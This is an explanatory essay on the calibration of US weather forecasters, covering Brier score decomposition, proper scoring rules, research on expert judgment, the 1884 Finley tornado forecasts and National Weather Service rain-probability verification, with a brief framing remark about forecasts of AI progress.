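# Why weather forecasters are well calibrated, and how far forecasters of AI share their conditions

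## Calibration, scoring and the conditions for learning from outcomes

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they use. Meteorologists usually call this property reliability. Most people are poorly calibrated, generally because they are too sure. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of the psychological research, report that predictions made with 90% confidence typically come true only about 70% of the time.

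Weather forecasters in the United States are the best-known exception. Their rain forecasts give the probability of precipitation, the chance of at least 0.01 inch at a point in the forecast area during a set period. When they forecast 70%, it rains about 70% of the time. Psychologists often attribute this calibration to feedback. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) write in *How generalizable is good judgment* that experts predict better when they have regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn. They name meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own fields.

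That may be right, but weather forecasters have several other advantages, and a list of well-calibrated professions cannot show which advantage explains good calibration. The answer matters outside meteorology because people now publish probabilities about the progress of artificial intelligence and about catastrophes it might cause. How far to trust those probabilities depends partly on which of the weather forecasters' conditions AI forecasters share.

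### What the scores measure

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A knows only the local climate and says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 90% on 20 of the days, 18 of which are wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help someone decide whether to pour concrete on a particular morning.

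The standard way to tell them apart is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*f* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Forecaster A is off by 0.7 on each of the 30 wet days and by 0.3 on each of the 70 dry ones, so A's score is (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.21. The same arithmetic gives B a score of 0.12. A forecaster who says 50% every day, as people often do when they know little about an event, scores 0.25. A does better than that because an event's long-run frequency, called its base rate (or climatology in meteorology), contains information.

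A single number does not show where the errors come from. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, sets out the split that Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, derived in 1973. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated, and the Brier score becomes

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term is the squared gap between the probability stated in each group and how often the event followed, averaged over all the forecasts. It measures error, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster has separated the days into groups with very different event frequencies, and it is subtracted in calculating the score. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate.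 It depends only on the events and is highest when they happen half the time.

For both A and B, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the reliability term is zero. A has a single group, whose frequency is the overall frequency, so its resolution is also zero. B's resolution is (20 × 0.6² + 80 × 0.15²) / 100 = 0.09, which accounts for all of B's advantage.

Because uncertainty is part of the score, raw Brier scores from different places or different kinds of event are not comparable. In a desert town where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who says 5% every day scores just under 0.05, far better than B, with no ability to tell one day from another. Meteorologists therefore convert the Brier score into a skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast, which is usually the base rate:

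Skill score = (reference score − forecaster's score) / reference score

B's skill is (0.21 − 0.12) / 0.21, or 43%. The desert forecaster's is zero. Two more forecasters show how much calibration and skill can differ. C sorts the days exactly as B does, but says 100% and 0% where B says 90% and 15%. D also sorts them the same way but reverses the labels, so its skill is negative, meaning that it scores worse than it would by always forecasting the base rate.

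| Forecaster | What he or she says | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0% |
| B | 90% on 20 days, 15% on 80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 43% |
| C | 100% on the same 20, 0% on the 80 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 33% |
| D | 15% on the same 20, 90% on the 80 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.68 | −225% |

C is overconfident but still clearly beats A, which is perfectly calibrated. D's forecasts carry exactly as much information as B's, but they would harm anyone who took them at face value.

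The same divergence occurs in practice. Brown examines experimental forecasts of aircraft icing near several large US cities, made by two experienced forecasters. In their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead, the average probability and the frequency of icing were both 52%. In their forecasts for the next one to eight hours, they overforecast, meaning that they gave icing higher probabilities than its frequency warranted. Their average probability was 46%, but icing occurred 35% of the time, and when they said 50% it occurred on only about a quarter of occasions. Judged on calibration alone, the longer-range forecasts would seem better, but the short-range forecasts were more informative. They had higher skill, 24% against 17%, because the forecasters separated icing from non-icing conditions better at short range.

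A clerk with C's and D's past forecasts and the rain record could correct their calibration. It has rained 90% of the times C said "100%", so the clerk could replace C's "100%" with 90% from then on. Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2006) argue in *The attributes of forecast systems* that calibration can in principle always be corrected from past records, provided that the records are long enough and that the forecaster's habits and the thing being forecast aren't changing. Such corrections don't raise resolution, which requires additional knowledge of how the atmosphere develops.

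Both provisos are hard to meet. If a forecaster says 70% on ten separate occasions and 70% is right, chance alone will typically move the observed frequency by about 14 percentage points in either direction. After a thousand such occasions, the figure is about 1.4 points. With only ten outcomes, it is hard to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from one whose 70% really means 55%. An analyst with few outcomes can pool different kinds of forecast to get a larger sample, but as Toth and colleagues point out, pooling can also hide errors that differ from one kind to another.

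### Scores that reward honesty

A forecaster who knows how he or she will be scored may shade the forecast to suit. A proper scoring rule is one that removes the temptation: its expected value is best when the forecaster states what he or she believes. The Brier score is proper. Someone who believes the chance of rain is *p* and announces *f* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

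The last term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*.

The score loses this property if the errors are not squared. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and the forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while saying 100% gives 0.30. The forecaster therefore does best by rounding every belief above 50% up to 100% and every belief below 50% down to zero. A weather office that scored its staff this way would train them to be poorly calibrated, however promptly it told them the results. Counting the percentage of "correct" forecasts has the same defect in a cruder form.

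A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only through the score, so it does little to keep a forecast honest if the forecaster cares more about being blamed for a missed storm than about a small change in the annual statistics.

### Subject knowledge and the expression of uncertainty

Winkler and Murphy (1968), a statistician and a meteorologist, proposed two standards for a good assessor of weather probabilities. The substantive standard concerns the assessor's knowledge of the subject. The normative standard concerns how the assessor expresses that knowledge, including whether the stated numbers obey the rules of probability and match what the assessor believes. A brilliant synoptic meteorologist who has never had to give odds may be strong on the substantive standard and weak on the normative one. Forecaster A is the opposite case, someone who knows very little about the subject but expresses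 that knowledge in exactly the right numbers.

The distinction roughly matches the split in the score. Subject knowledge mainly improves resolution, and skill with numbers mainly improves calibration, but they correspond only loosely because a forecaster can honestly report a belief that is systematically wrong. The distinction also implies that "learning from feedback" covers two processes. Forecasters learn about weather by repeatedly seeing a certain wind shift bring rain, and they learn what 70% means by seeing a chart that shows it rained on only half the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Psychologists call information like the chart "calibration feedback" and news of what happened after each forecast "outcome feedback".

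Forecasters do not learn calibration well from outcome feedback alone. A rain gauge shows whether it rained, but a single wet or dry day does not show whether 70% was the right probability. Forecasters can judge that only from a record of many forecasts and outcomes, which somebody has to compile.

### When experience produces good judgment

Psychologists who asked when experts deserve trust mostly studied accuracy rather than calibration. By the early 1990s their findings looked contradictory. Researchers on decision making kept finding that experienced professionals judged badly, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts outclassed novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different jobs. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while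 the cognitive scientists had favoured static subjects such as physics. In Shanteau's theory, an expert's competence depends on domain knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics. Earlier work had neglected the last of these.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, 2009) summarises Shanteau's findings on which professions perform well. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others poorly. The favourable tasks tended to be repetitive and fairly predictable, to concern things rather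 than people, to break down into parts, and to come with feedback and decision aids. Daily rain forecasting has nearly all of the favourable features, but Shanteau also counted unchanging material as an advantage, and the atmosphere is always changing. These findings are correlations across occupations, and the favourable features tend to occur together, so the findings give little help in ranking their importance.

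Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were strikingly good. They expected to disagree but largely did not. In their account, skilled intuition is recognition, in which a person recognises a pattern stored in memory and draws the answer from it. Developing this skill requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A regular environment can still involve plenty of chance, as poker does, and a good player still improves at recognising favourable bets.

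They argue that no amount of experience will help where the regularity is missing. Their example is the political scientist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts, in which specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events years ahead. Larrick and Feiler likewise say that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value, yet he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. This is one man's recollection, not an experiment, but it counts against the view that knowing the outcomes is enough to learn from them. The assessors could have learned from the feedback to state less confidence, but not to pick good officers if the interviews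 held few usable cues.

Kahneman and Klein explain how people learn to tell one situation from another, which in scoring terms is resolution, so their theory does not directly explain the weather forecasters' calibration. A predictable task is not strictly necessary for calibration. Forecaster A shows that someone in a wholly unpredictable environment can still be perfectly calibrated by knowing the base rate and always forecasting it. But predictability may make calibration easier to learn and more worthwhile, since a forecaster who can only repeat the base rate has little reason to think about the numbers.

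Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished kind from wicked learning environments, and first used "wicked" for situations in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The standard example of a wicked environment comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital was famous for spotting typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues, moving from one to the next, and his diagnoses always proved right because he was infecting the patients. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story and redefines the terms by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they don't.

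Hogarth himself uses meteorology as an example of a kind learning environment. *Is teaching a wicked game*, an essay on education, quotes his comparison of a weather forecaster with an emergency-room physician who must decide fast. The forecaster knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and gets accurate and timely feedback. She also has an advantage over the typhoid doctor, because predicting rain does not cause it. The later definition is harder to meet, because even a forecaster with years of excellent feedback on ordinary showers may face a kind of storm seen twice in a career, and the setting in which she learned then no longer matches the one in which she must forecast.

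Kahneman and Klein call the result fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some parts of a job but little or none in others, and they think it is normal in most professions. One of their examples is that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and precipitation better than hail. Weather forecasters may therefore be well calibrated on some kinds of forecast but not others, and an explanation of their rain forecasts should also account for their weaker ones.

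The psychologist Gideon Keren proposed a narrower idea that deals directly with calibration. In a 1987 study comparing expert and amateur bridge players' estimates of whether a contract would be made, he distinguished related items, where the outcome of one carries information about the next, from unrelated ones. Every bridge hand is new, but the same considerations bear on each, so a player who keeps failing in contracts that looked safe learns something useful for later hands. Psychologists had done much of their work on overconfidence with general-knowledge quizzes, whose items are unrelated. Finding out which of two rivers is longer does not help anyone judge which of two composers was born first. Tomorrow's rain is related to today's in Keren's sense. If he was right, the number of past outcomes matters less than how many of them resemble the current case, and a forecaster could get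 a lot of prompt feedback on unrelated questions and gain little from it.

### Five candidate explanations

Weather forecasters have nearly all the advantages these writers mention at once, so we cannot tell from their success with rain alone what causes it. There are at least five possible explanations. All could be true together, but they lead to different expectations about cases where one of the advantages is missing.

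The familiar explanation for weather forecasters' good calibration is that they make the same kind of forecast day after day and soon learn the result. If this explanation is right, calibration should improve with practice and feedback even among people who know no meteorology, and it should worsen where events are rare or slow to resolve.

Honest scoring is a separate condition, because an office can know every outcome and still score its forecasts badly. It requires a proper scoring rule, a sensible reference forecast and a complete record, with no bad days removed. On this view, calibration should depend on how an institution checks its forecasts, and forecasters who see many outcomes but are scored by a bad rule should err in the direction the rule favours.

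Forecasters also have incentives other than their score. Employers, customers and the public react differently to rain that nobody predicted than to predicted rain that never falls, so a forecaster who knows the right probability may publish a different one. Where this happens, forecasts should err towards the mistake that people mind less, and more experience should not correct the bias.

Forecasters also usually receive guidance, a forecast from a computer or statistical model, before deciding on a number. If the guidance is already well calibrated, a forecaster could be well calibrated just by leaving it unchanged, and some of the credit given to trained human judgment would be misplaced.

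The last possible explanation is the task itself. The atmosphere is fairly predictable over a day or two, and it follows the same physics every year. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) found that forecasters' temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate and agreed closely with one another. A simple linear regression did about as well as the forecasters, and the properties of the two tasks predicted how the results differed between them. These findings concern accuracy, not calibration. But if a simple regression can match the experts, much of their success may come from the regularity of what they forecast, and the same people should do noticeably worse when forecasting something less regular.

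## The 1884 tornado forecasts and the start of forecast scoring

Meteorologists could compare their forecasts with the weather long before they agreed on how to score them. Weather services in the United States and western Europe began forecasting from charts of current observations between 1850 and 1870, and people soon disputed how good the forecasts were. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, dates the first substantial work on scoring to 1884, when a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment.

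The Signal Corps ran the country's weather service at the time. From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Park Finley made forecasts twice a day for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. For each district he stated whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. In checking the results he treated these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado", and he counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud had clearly passed within the district during the period. His published figures, pooled, come to this:

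| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* says he claimed an accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6%. "Claimed" is a little strong, since Finley printed the percentages in a table and, as Murphy points out, did not comment on them.

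Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could beat Finley by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That forecast would have been right on 2,752 of 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%. Gilbert called Finley's work encouraging in the opening of his article, which Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*. Gilbert objected only to the scoring, which gave the same credit for correctly forecasting a rare event as for correctly forecasting its absence.

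The overall percentage also didn't show how well Finley could tell when tornadoes were more likely. He forecast 28 of the 51 tornado occasions, a hit rate of 55%. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 72%. But tornadoes are rare, and they occurred about 33 times as often when he forecast one (28% of occasions) as when he didn't (0.9%). The constant forecast had a higher percentage correct, but it is the same on every occasion.

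Some of the false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations, but he wrote that they did not cover the districts adequately and that the reports were still incomplete. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, thinks the sparse network is the most likely reason Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as his observers recorded.

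### The replacement scores

Gilbert proposed a score that leaves out the 2,680 easy successes. He started with the hits as a share of all the occasions when Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. He then subtracted the hits that luck would provide. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits, so

Gilbert score = (28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.22

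A perfect forecaster scores 1. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero because it never produces a hit, which corrects the fault in Finley's percentage. Beh (2024) observes in *Looking Into the i of the Storm* that Gilbert's estimate of the lucky hits is the same quantity statisticians later used to analyse tables of this kind, in a method they usually trace to Francis Galton and Karl Pearson.

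The logician Charles Sanders Peirce published a different answer in November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random guesser the rest, and worked out what share the infallible one must have made to produce Finley's table. That share is the hit rate minus the proportion of tornado-free occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52. In 1888 the mathematician Myrick Doolittle adjusted Finley's own percentage for chance and got 0.36. Meteorologists now call Doolittle's measure the Heidke skill score, after Heidke, who proposed it again in 1926.

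Finley's forecasts therefore score 0.22, 0.36 or 0.52, depending on which successes the measure counts and how it allows for luck. All three measures give the constant forecast a zero. Doolittle didn't recommend his own figure. He thought that averaging such different kinds of success was worthless, and that removing chance from the average only made this harder to see.

Gilbert, a geologist, found the fault by doing a different calculation with Finley's published figures. Finley had made thousands of forecasts and had an outcome, however imperfect, for each. But he could not learn from the outcomes alone that a person who knew nothing would have had a higher percentage of correct forecasts. He also needed a baseline, which Gilbert supplied. This is good evidence that seeing outcomes is not enough to correct a forecaster's view of his own performance.

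The episode is weaker evidence that public criticism improves forecasts. In October 1885, more than a year after Gilbert's article, The St. Paul Daily Globe's *Predicting Tornadoes* still called Finley's "percentage of verification" gratifying. G. E. Curtis applied Gilbert's score to Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and got 0.14, lower than for the first season. One month is too little to show a decline, but it shows no improvement. Curtis mainly blamed the fixed districts and proposed an area that forecasters could move each day to wherever they expected tornadoes.

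According to Corfidi (1999), in *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center*, a ban on the word "tornado" kept the Signal Corps from releasing the forecasts to the public after 1886, because the chief signal officer believed that predictions would cause more fear than the tornadoes themselves. The Weather Bureau, which took over forecasting from the Signal Corps, did not lift the ban until 1938.

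### Weather offices check their own forecasts

The German marine observatory, the Seewarte, was already keeping more detailed records than a single percentage. From 1886 its staff compiled full tables comparing their forecasts of temperature, wind and precipitation with what followed. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen showed the value of such tables with two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. After month-ahead forecasts of warm weather, it was warm 17% of the time and cold 50%. After month-ahead forecasts of cold, the figures were 14% and 54%, so the forecast made almost no difference to what a reader should expect. With the daily forecasts, warm weather followed 77% of the "warm" forecasts and cold weather followed 95% of the "cold" ones. Tables like these show a forecast's resolution directly. Köppen wanted the offices to keep strict tables for their own use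 and to give the public a plain statement with concrete examples.

H. H. Clayton tried a similar table on forecasts made every day except Sunday at Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts during the first three months of 1889. Clayton argued that people already know the climate where they live, so a forecast has value only if it beats that knowledge. Meteorologists still use this base-rate standard, which is more demanding than Gilbert's comparison with chance. He also wanted written rules for how leniently to score vague forecasts, so that the person checking could not be generous. In 1891 he urged the national weather service to verify all its forecasts this way, partly because its forecasters would learn from the tables.

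H. A. Hazen argued in 1892 that an expert should assess a forecast against the map the forecaster had used, rather than against later maps, which showed the weather that followed. Forecasters assessed this way would learn whether a colleague found their reasoning sound, but not whether their forecasts had been correct.

Clayton's side had the better argument, but most meteorologists forgot the discussion. Murphy found that later researchers had reinvented both Gilbert's and Peirce's measures at least twice, usually under new names, and that the original papers had little direct influence for a century.

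### From yes or no to degrees of confidence

Finley's forecasts also gave no probabilities, a weakness that none of the corrected scores could repair. If "tornado" is read as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, his Brier score is 95 / 2,803 = 0.034. Always giving the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.018, so his skill on this reading is −90%. Replacing "tornado" with 28% and "no tornado" with 0.9%, the frequencies with which tornadoes followed each forecast, lowers the Brier score to 0.015 and raises the skill to +14%. Using frequencies from the same season makes him look slightly better than he should, but the two calculations assume the same knowledge of tornadoes and differ only in how it is expressed.

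Probabilities also matter to the people who use the forecasts. In an 1890 discussion of the economic value of the Signal Service's forecasts, a writer named Nichols argued that the more a correct warning saves relative to the harm a false one does, the lower the probability needed to justify a warning. A 28% chance may be enough to justify a tornado warning but not a forecast of rain. A forecaster who can only say yes or no has to choose the same threshold for all readers. Nichols concluded that forecasters should indicate how certain they were.

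William Ernest Cooke, who ran the observatory in Perth, Western Australia, put this into practice (see Hutchison, 1980, *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*). In 1906 he published a scale that rated each part of a forecast from 1 to 5. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* (Gill, 2008) reproduces it. A 5 meant almost absolute certainty, a 4 that the forecast might be wrong about once in ten times, and a 3 that it would probably be wrong about four times in ten. A 2 meant possible but unlikely, and a 1 meant barely possible. For example, Cooke might give fine weather across a district a 5 and a few light showers on its coast a 2.

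Cooke was long credited as the first to treat uncertainty explicitly in weather forecasts, although Murphy (1998) reports in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* that parts of the reasoning are older. The grades made a new kind of check possible. Anyone could collect the forecasts marked 4 and count the failures. If a quarter had failed, the forecaster was overconfident. Finley's percentage could not have shown this, because he expressed the same confidence in every forecast.

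### Playing the system

A flawed score can mislead its readers and also distort the forecasts themselves. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that verification pushed forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) explains that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than what the weather will do.

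Finley's measure shows how this happens. Anyone trying to maximise the percentage correct should forecast a tornado only when its chance is above 50%. Tornadoes followed only 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts, so by this measure he should have issued hardly any. Stephenson calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin each time he was about to forecast a tornado and dropped about half of those forecasts:

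| | Percent correct | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Gilbert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 55% | 72% | 0.22 |
| About half his tornado forecasts dropped at random | 97.4% | 27% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0% | no tornado forecasts | 0 |

Each step down the table improves the percentage and makes the forecasts less useful.

Even when a score corrects for chance, forecasters can improve it by predicting tornadoes they think are unlikely. Under Peirce's score, a correct tornado forecast adds 1/51 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 1/2,752. Forecasting a tornado therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of one is above 51/2,803, or 1.8%, which was the average risk. With the same beliefs about the weather, a forecaster would issue a great many warnings to maximize this score but almost none to maximize the uncorrected one.

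It is less clear how much forecasters really did this. Brier offered no data on it, and Stephenson's coin example is only arithmetic. Finley plainly did not forecast to maximize his own score, or he would not have forecast 100 tornadoes. His measure gave a distorted picture of how good his forecasts were, but apparently did not affect what he forecast. Forecasters can also have a reason to overforecast that is unrelated to scores. CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, notes in its guide to verification that deliberately overforecasting a rare event such as airport fog may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences.

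Brier's answer was to have forecasters state probabilities and to score them with a proper rule. He gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 in his original version, which counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so gives twice the figure used today. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, but a forecaster couldn't have known beforehand that it would rain three times out of ten. If the climate record had suggested 20%, a forecaster who said that every time would have scored 0.44.

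By then members of the Weather Bureau's Short Range Forecast Development Section had been using the score for several months on experimental rain forecasts covering six-hour periods. Some criticised it at first, which Brier put down partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence. He also grouped one forecaster's series of 85 forecasts into five bands by stated probability. It rained no more than half the time in every band, including the one for forecasts of 80% or more, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The sample is small, but working in meteorology had evidently not made this forecaster well calibrated.

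The national weather service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965 and scored them with a slightly modified version of Brier's rule, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988). Murphy and Winkler (1984), in *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, call meteorology unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail. But an office can score every forecast without telling its forecasters how well calibrated they are.

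## Rain probabilities from the US weather service and from the Weather Channel

From October 1965 to March 1966, forecasters in the western offices of the Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service) practised giving rain probabilities that the public did not see. Regional staff scored the forecasts and sent the results to the offices every month.

A few forecast offices had already been giving the public rain probabilities for years. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports that a private firm, the Travelers Weather Service, began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and that the Bureau's Los Angeles and San Francisco offices followed in 1956 and 1957. In June 1965 George Cressman, who directed the Bureau's meteorological services, wrote to the regional directors about extending the practice. He thought most people would find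 verification statistics hard to use, and that probabilities were the most practical way to tell them how uncertain a forecast was. His memorandum and the western offices' instructions appear in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966).

### The programme of 1965

Each probability was the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at the official rain gauge. Four times a day, the forecaster gave a probability for each of five periods covering about three days. The 3 a.m. forecast started with "today", from 5 a.m. to 5 p.m., and continued with three more 12-hour periods and then one of 24 hours. The forecaster could choose among 13 probabilities: 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, and then every multiple of ten up to 100%.

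Each day's data sheet had columns for three forecasts: the guidance from a larger forecast centre, the local forecaster's own number, and the base rate for that place and time of year. Afterwards the local office entered the rainfall and worked out the squared error by hand. The regional headquarters in Salt Lake City then calculated how much each office had improved on the base rate.

Diemer (1965), in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, assured forecasters that they could not improve their scores by stating a probability other than the one they believed. In his example, a forecaster who has correctly judged the chance of rain to be 30% scores 0.21 on average by saying 30% and 0.22 by saying 40%, where lower is better. A forecaster with another reason to say 40% would therefore lose little by saying it.

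From January to March 1966, another 16 offices joined a shorter programme in which they plotted their own reliability curves, which compare each forecast probability with how often it then rained. So before the region's public programme began, the Bureau's forecasters had a proper score, a base rate to beat and, at some offices, feedback on their calibration.

Diemer concluded that nearly all the offices had become proficient. Local forecasts were on average 21% better than the base rate up to 36 hours ahead, and 6% better from 36 to 72 hours. It is less clear whether the routine was the cause. Forecasters in Salt Lake City had already given reliable low probabilities between 1960 and 1964, though their high probabilities were too high. In December 1965, after three months of scoring in the region, headquarters was still complaining of "considerable over-forecasting" at the higher values.

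The nationwide public programme, which later accounts date to 1965, did not reach the whole western region until spring 1966. Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, scored the first full year of public forecasts from 43 western stations. The median station improved on the base rate by 44% for "today", 18% for "tonight" and 8% for "tomorrow". About a tenth of the stations did worse than the base rate for "tomorrow".

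Dickey urged every forecaster to keep a personal record and draw a reliability graph from it, because the station averages did not show how individuals performed. He expected this to improve reliability but not resolution, and poor resolution accounted for most of the error. To improve resolution, forecasters needed to study each weather situation more closely, forecast the large-scale circulation better and learn more about how rain in their area depended on it. He also warned that his average measure of reliability made the forecasters look better than they were, because many of their forecasts were for 10% or less, where the errors were small.

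### What the forecasters meant by 40%

The official forecast is an average point probability. Imagine the forecast area as *K* points, with a chance of rain *p*ᵢ at each. The forecast is then

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *K*

The average point probability is also the share of the area that the forecaster should expect to get wet. It differs from the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which is at least as high as the chance at any single point. If a storm is certain to soak half of a city and miss the rest, the average point probability is 50%, but the chance of rain somewhere in the city is 100%.

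In practice forecasters usually assumed that the chance of rain was the same everywhere in the area, and the Weather Service checked the forecast at a single gauge. Winkler and Murphy report that in a survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official definition, while 35.6% preferred the area probability, the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Some admitted to using other definitions in their official forecasts. A forecaster who gave the area probability would appear to overforecast at the gauge even if he or she had judged the weather perfectly, and the score would not show that the definition was the cause.

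### The evidence for good calibration

Psychologists usually cite Murphy and Winkler (1977), *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, for the forecasters' calibration. Murphy and Winkler concluded from routine rain forecasts and experiments with temperature forecasts that weather forecasters can state probabilities reliably. The rain forecasts in their sample were about 31% better than the base rate across all lead times.

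Murphy and Winkler later qualified this praise in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992), which examined the full pattern of forecasts and outcomes instead of a few summary scores. The sampled forecasts were relatively well calibrated and unbiased but somewhat lacking in resolution. Between the shortest and longest of three lead times, skill fell from 57% to 30% in the cool half of the year and from 37% to 21% in the warm half.

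In a much larger check, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined 1.4 million National Weather Service forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010, made one to three days ahead for 734 stations. On average, the Weather Service's probabilities of rain were too low. In the warm season, its next-day forecasts averaged 19%, but it rained 22% of the time. Forecasts made three days ahead averaged 16%, with the same frequency of rain. Most of the individual probability values failed the study's calibration test. For next-day forecasts in the warm season, only the 10% and 90% values passed, though 20% and 30% came very close.

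The test is strict, however. With 10,000 forecasts of 40%, a forecaster fails if the observed frequency is more than about 1.3 percentage points away. The test also treats every forecast as independent, although one storm can wet dozens of stations. Bickel and colleagues suggest adding five points to next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% to improve their calibration, so the Weather Service's 70% was closer to a 75% chance of rain. The Weather Service's website did not show 0% and seldom showed 10%, so the researchers had to count every missing number as zero, which may have exaggerated the dry bias.

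The familiar claim about 70% forecasts is therefore roughly right. The remaining calibration errors had little effect on the Brier score, in which the resolution term was about ten times the reliability term. Resolution declined steadily from one day ahead to three, while reliability barely changed, as one would expect if forecasters knew less about later days and reduced their confidence accordingly.

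Even next-day forecasts had limited resolution. When rain fell in the warm season, the Weather Service was about equally likely to have forecast any probability from 20% to 60%, and had very rarely forecast 90% or 100%. In the cool season, next-day skill ranged from 28% in the northern Plains and Rockies to 52% in the Southeast. Forecasters everywhere had the same employer and scoring rule, so much of that range must come from how hard the local weather is to predict.

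### The comparison with physicians

Psychologists often contrast weather forecasters with physicians. In a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, physicians at a clinic estimated the chance of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with a cough. Of the patients they gave the highest probabilities, nearly 90%, fewer than one in five had pneumonia.

The physicians had a harder probability to estimate than the weather forecasters did, so the contrast between them, though real, is weak evidence about which profession has better judgment. Suppose that 3% of patients with a cough have pneumonia, and that a certain sign multiplies the odds by ten. A patient with the sign still has only a 24% chance of pneumonia. Measurable rain falls in about 21% of 12-hour periods in the United States, so evidence of the same strength would raise its chance to 73%. Someone who neglects these base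 rates will therefore be far more overconfident about pneumonia than about rain.

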